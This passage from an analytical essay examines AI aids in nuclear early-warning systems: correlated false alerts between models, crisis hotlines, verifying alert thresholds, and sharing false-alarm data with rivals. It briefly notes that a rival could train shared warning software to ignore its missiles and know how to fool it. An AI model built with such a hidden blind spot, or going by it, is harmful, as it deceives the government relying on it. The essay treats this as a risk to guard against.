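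A state with exposed missiles therefore has to protect them before it can safely wait. But AI may make it less willing to wait. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that fear of falling behind could lead a state to automate more of its nuclear forces, or to adopt a launch-on-warning posture.

### Separate evidence and different models

The United States uses both infrared and radar sensors to confirm an attack. A government could preserve this check by giving each kind of sensor its own AI aid and withholding each aid's result from the other until both have finished.

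Suppose officers treat an alert as confirmed only if two aids agree, and each aid gives one false alert in 10,000 eight-hour watches. The table shows how often both would give a false alert in the same watch. Gorbett and colleagues found the first two correlations between language models judging claims, so these are only a rough guide to warning software. The third correlation is invented.

| The two aids | Correlation between false alerts | Average time between joint false alerts |
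| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model family, same evidence | 0.36 | 25 years |
| Different families, same evidence | 0.26 | 35 years |
| Different sensors | 0.01 | 900 years |
| Fully independent | 0 | 91,000 years |

Buying a second model from another company helps a little. Giving each model separate evidence could help far more, though even a correlation of 0.01 between their errors would account for almost all of the remaining joint errors. Two aids that seem separate may also share a processed data feed. During the false alarm of November 1979, for example, two different models reading NORAD's screens could both have reported an attack.

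Requiring two aids to agree before confirming an attack lowers the false alarm rate, but it also lowers the detection rate. If each aid detects 99 percent of attacks and their misses are independent, both will detect about 98 percent. The greater danger is that an attacker could prevent any confirmation by blinding the sensor that one of them relies on. Officers would need a rule for that case, and the sudden loss of a sensor would itself be evidence of an attack.

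If opposing governments used different AI models, it would also be less likely that both leaders in a game of Chicken receive advice to hold firm, but each government can choose only its own model.

### Calling the other side

A hotline is most useful when one government knows something that would calm the other. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). ABC News describes the proposal as an alert system for AI problems that could threaten national security. That description is broad enough to include a mistake by an AI warning aid, if the two governments choose to use the channel that way.

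In the earlier example of falling debris, A faces a 30 percent chance of a mistaken attack by B, and A's threshold for striking first is 20 percent. If a call has more than a one in three chance of stopping an attack that B would otherwise launch, the risk falls below the threshold and A has no reason to strike. The call works by making B less likely to act on its false alarm, and it requires no change to either side's warning system.

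A government planning a surprise attack would make the same call, so B should believe it only if A supplies something B can check, such as the time and orbit of the debris, which B could compare with its own space tracking. Software could prepare that data within seconds, but the call would still have to reach someone with authority during the eight minutes or so that a president might have.

### What a rival cannot see

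An agreement to make warning systems less sensitive would address the adoption dilemma directly, but it faces Schelling's enforcement problem because alert criteria are instructions, which a rival cannot observe. Two countries with identical radars could have very different values of b if one tells its officers to wait for a second report and the other doesn't. Those instructions take effect only in an emergency, so a peacetime inspector may have nothing to observe.

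Schelling thought that one setting, having no warning system at all, might be visible. He also saw a political obstacle. How much warning a country needs depends on how likely its rival is to attack without provocation, and no government wants to admit in a negotiation that it might launch such an attack.

AI makes verification harder in one respect, because outsiders can't see that a country lacks a program the way they can see that it lacks a radar station. Unlike an officer's nerve, a program's alert threshold is a number that an inspector could read, but the government could change it as soon as the inspector left. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no means of verifying human control of each other's nuclear weapons.

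The Arms Control Association recommends independent audits and regular reports. Audits could show a government that its own forces were breaking its rules. They might also reassure a rival in calm times, but the rival could not rely on last year's audit during a crisis. Inspectors would find it easier to confirm that warning software has no physical connection to launch systems, because that is a fact about equipment. However, nuclear states would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into their launch networks.

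### Improving the rival's warning system

Schelling's alternative was for rivals to improve their warning systems, even if the richer side had to pay for both. The recipient could then see the improvement without having to trust a promise.

Whether this works for AI depends on the kind of improvement. The table gives A's value when A improves only B's warning system, using Schelling's payoffs with h at 0.8 and both baselines at 8 percent. The starting values differ because the examples begin with different warning systems. In the last column, the attacker gains nothing from a successful surprise attack but the victim still loses 0.8, which is closer to the view of a government with no wish to attack.

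| What A gives B | A's value | A's value if surprise brings no gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer false alarms at the same detection rate | 0.813 → 0.826 | 0.806 → 0.819 |
| Fewer false alarms and very cheap extra detection | 0.830 → 0.806 | 0.797 → 0.799 |
| Cheap extra detection only | 0.846 → 0.799 | 0.817 → 0.793 |

In the first row, both sides start at a detection rate of 0.9, and the gift cuts the probability that B attacks on a false alarm from 2 to 0.5 percent. A gains in both columns, so Schelling's suggestion works. In the last row, B uses the gift to become more sensitive, which makes A less safe.

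The case for the gift is less clear in the middle row, where B's system starts with a b of 1 percent at a detection rate of 0.5. The gift removes those false alarms, but B then raises its detection rate to 0.9, which brings b back to 0.8 percent. The chance that at least one side attacks falls slightly, from 17.0 to 16.9 percent. But A counts the gift as a loss if it values its ability to surprise B. A government that refused this bargain might be revealing something about its intentions, or it might just believe that a threat of surprise helps to deter B.

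The larger obstacle is trust. B would be reckless to install a rival's software in its early-warning network, since A might have trained it to ignore A's missiles and would know how to fool it. Sharing one program would also make the two sides' errors more alike.

A could give B data instead. Recordings of sunlight on clouds, falling rocket bodies and civilian space launches would let B train and test its own software on events that have caused false alarms, and B could check many of them against its own records. Advance notice of missile exercises would also help B avoid false alarms, and might have prevented the one in March 1980. A could do this without showing B what an attack by A would look like. B might still use its better software to look for fainter signals, as in the middle row, so A would have to trust that B mostly wanted fewer false alarms.

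A neutral organisation could hold the recordings. According to ABC News, UNIDIR opened a centre on AI and security in the summer of 2026 with money from all five NPT nuclear powers. However, the centre's announced work consists of a forum on military AI, voluntary guidelines for industry and a project on misuse by armed groups.
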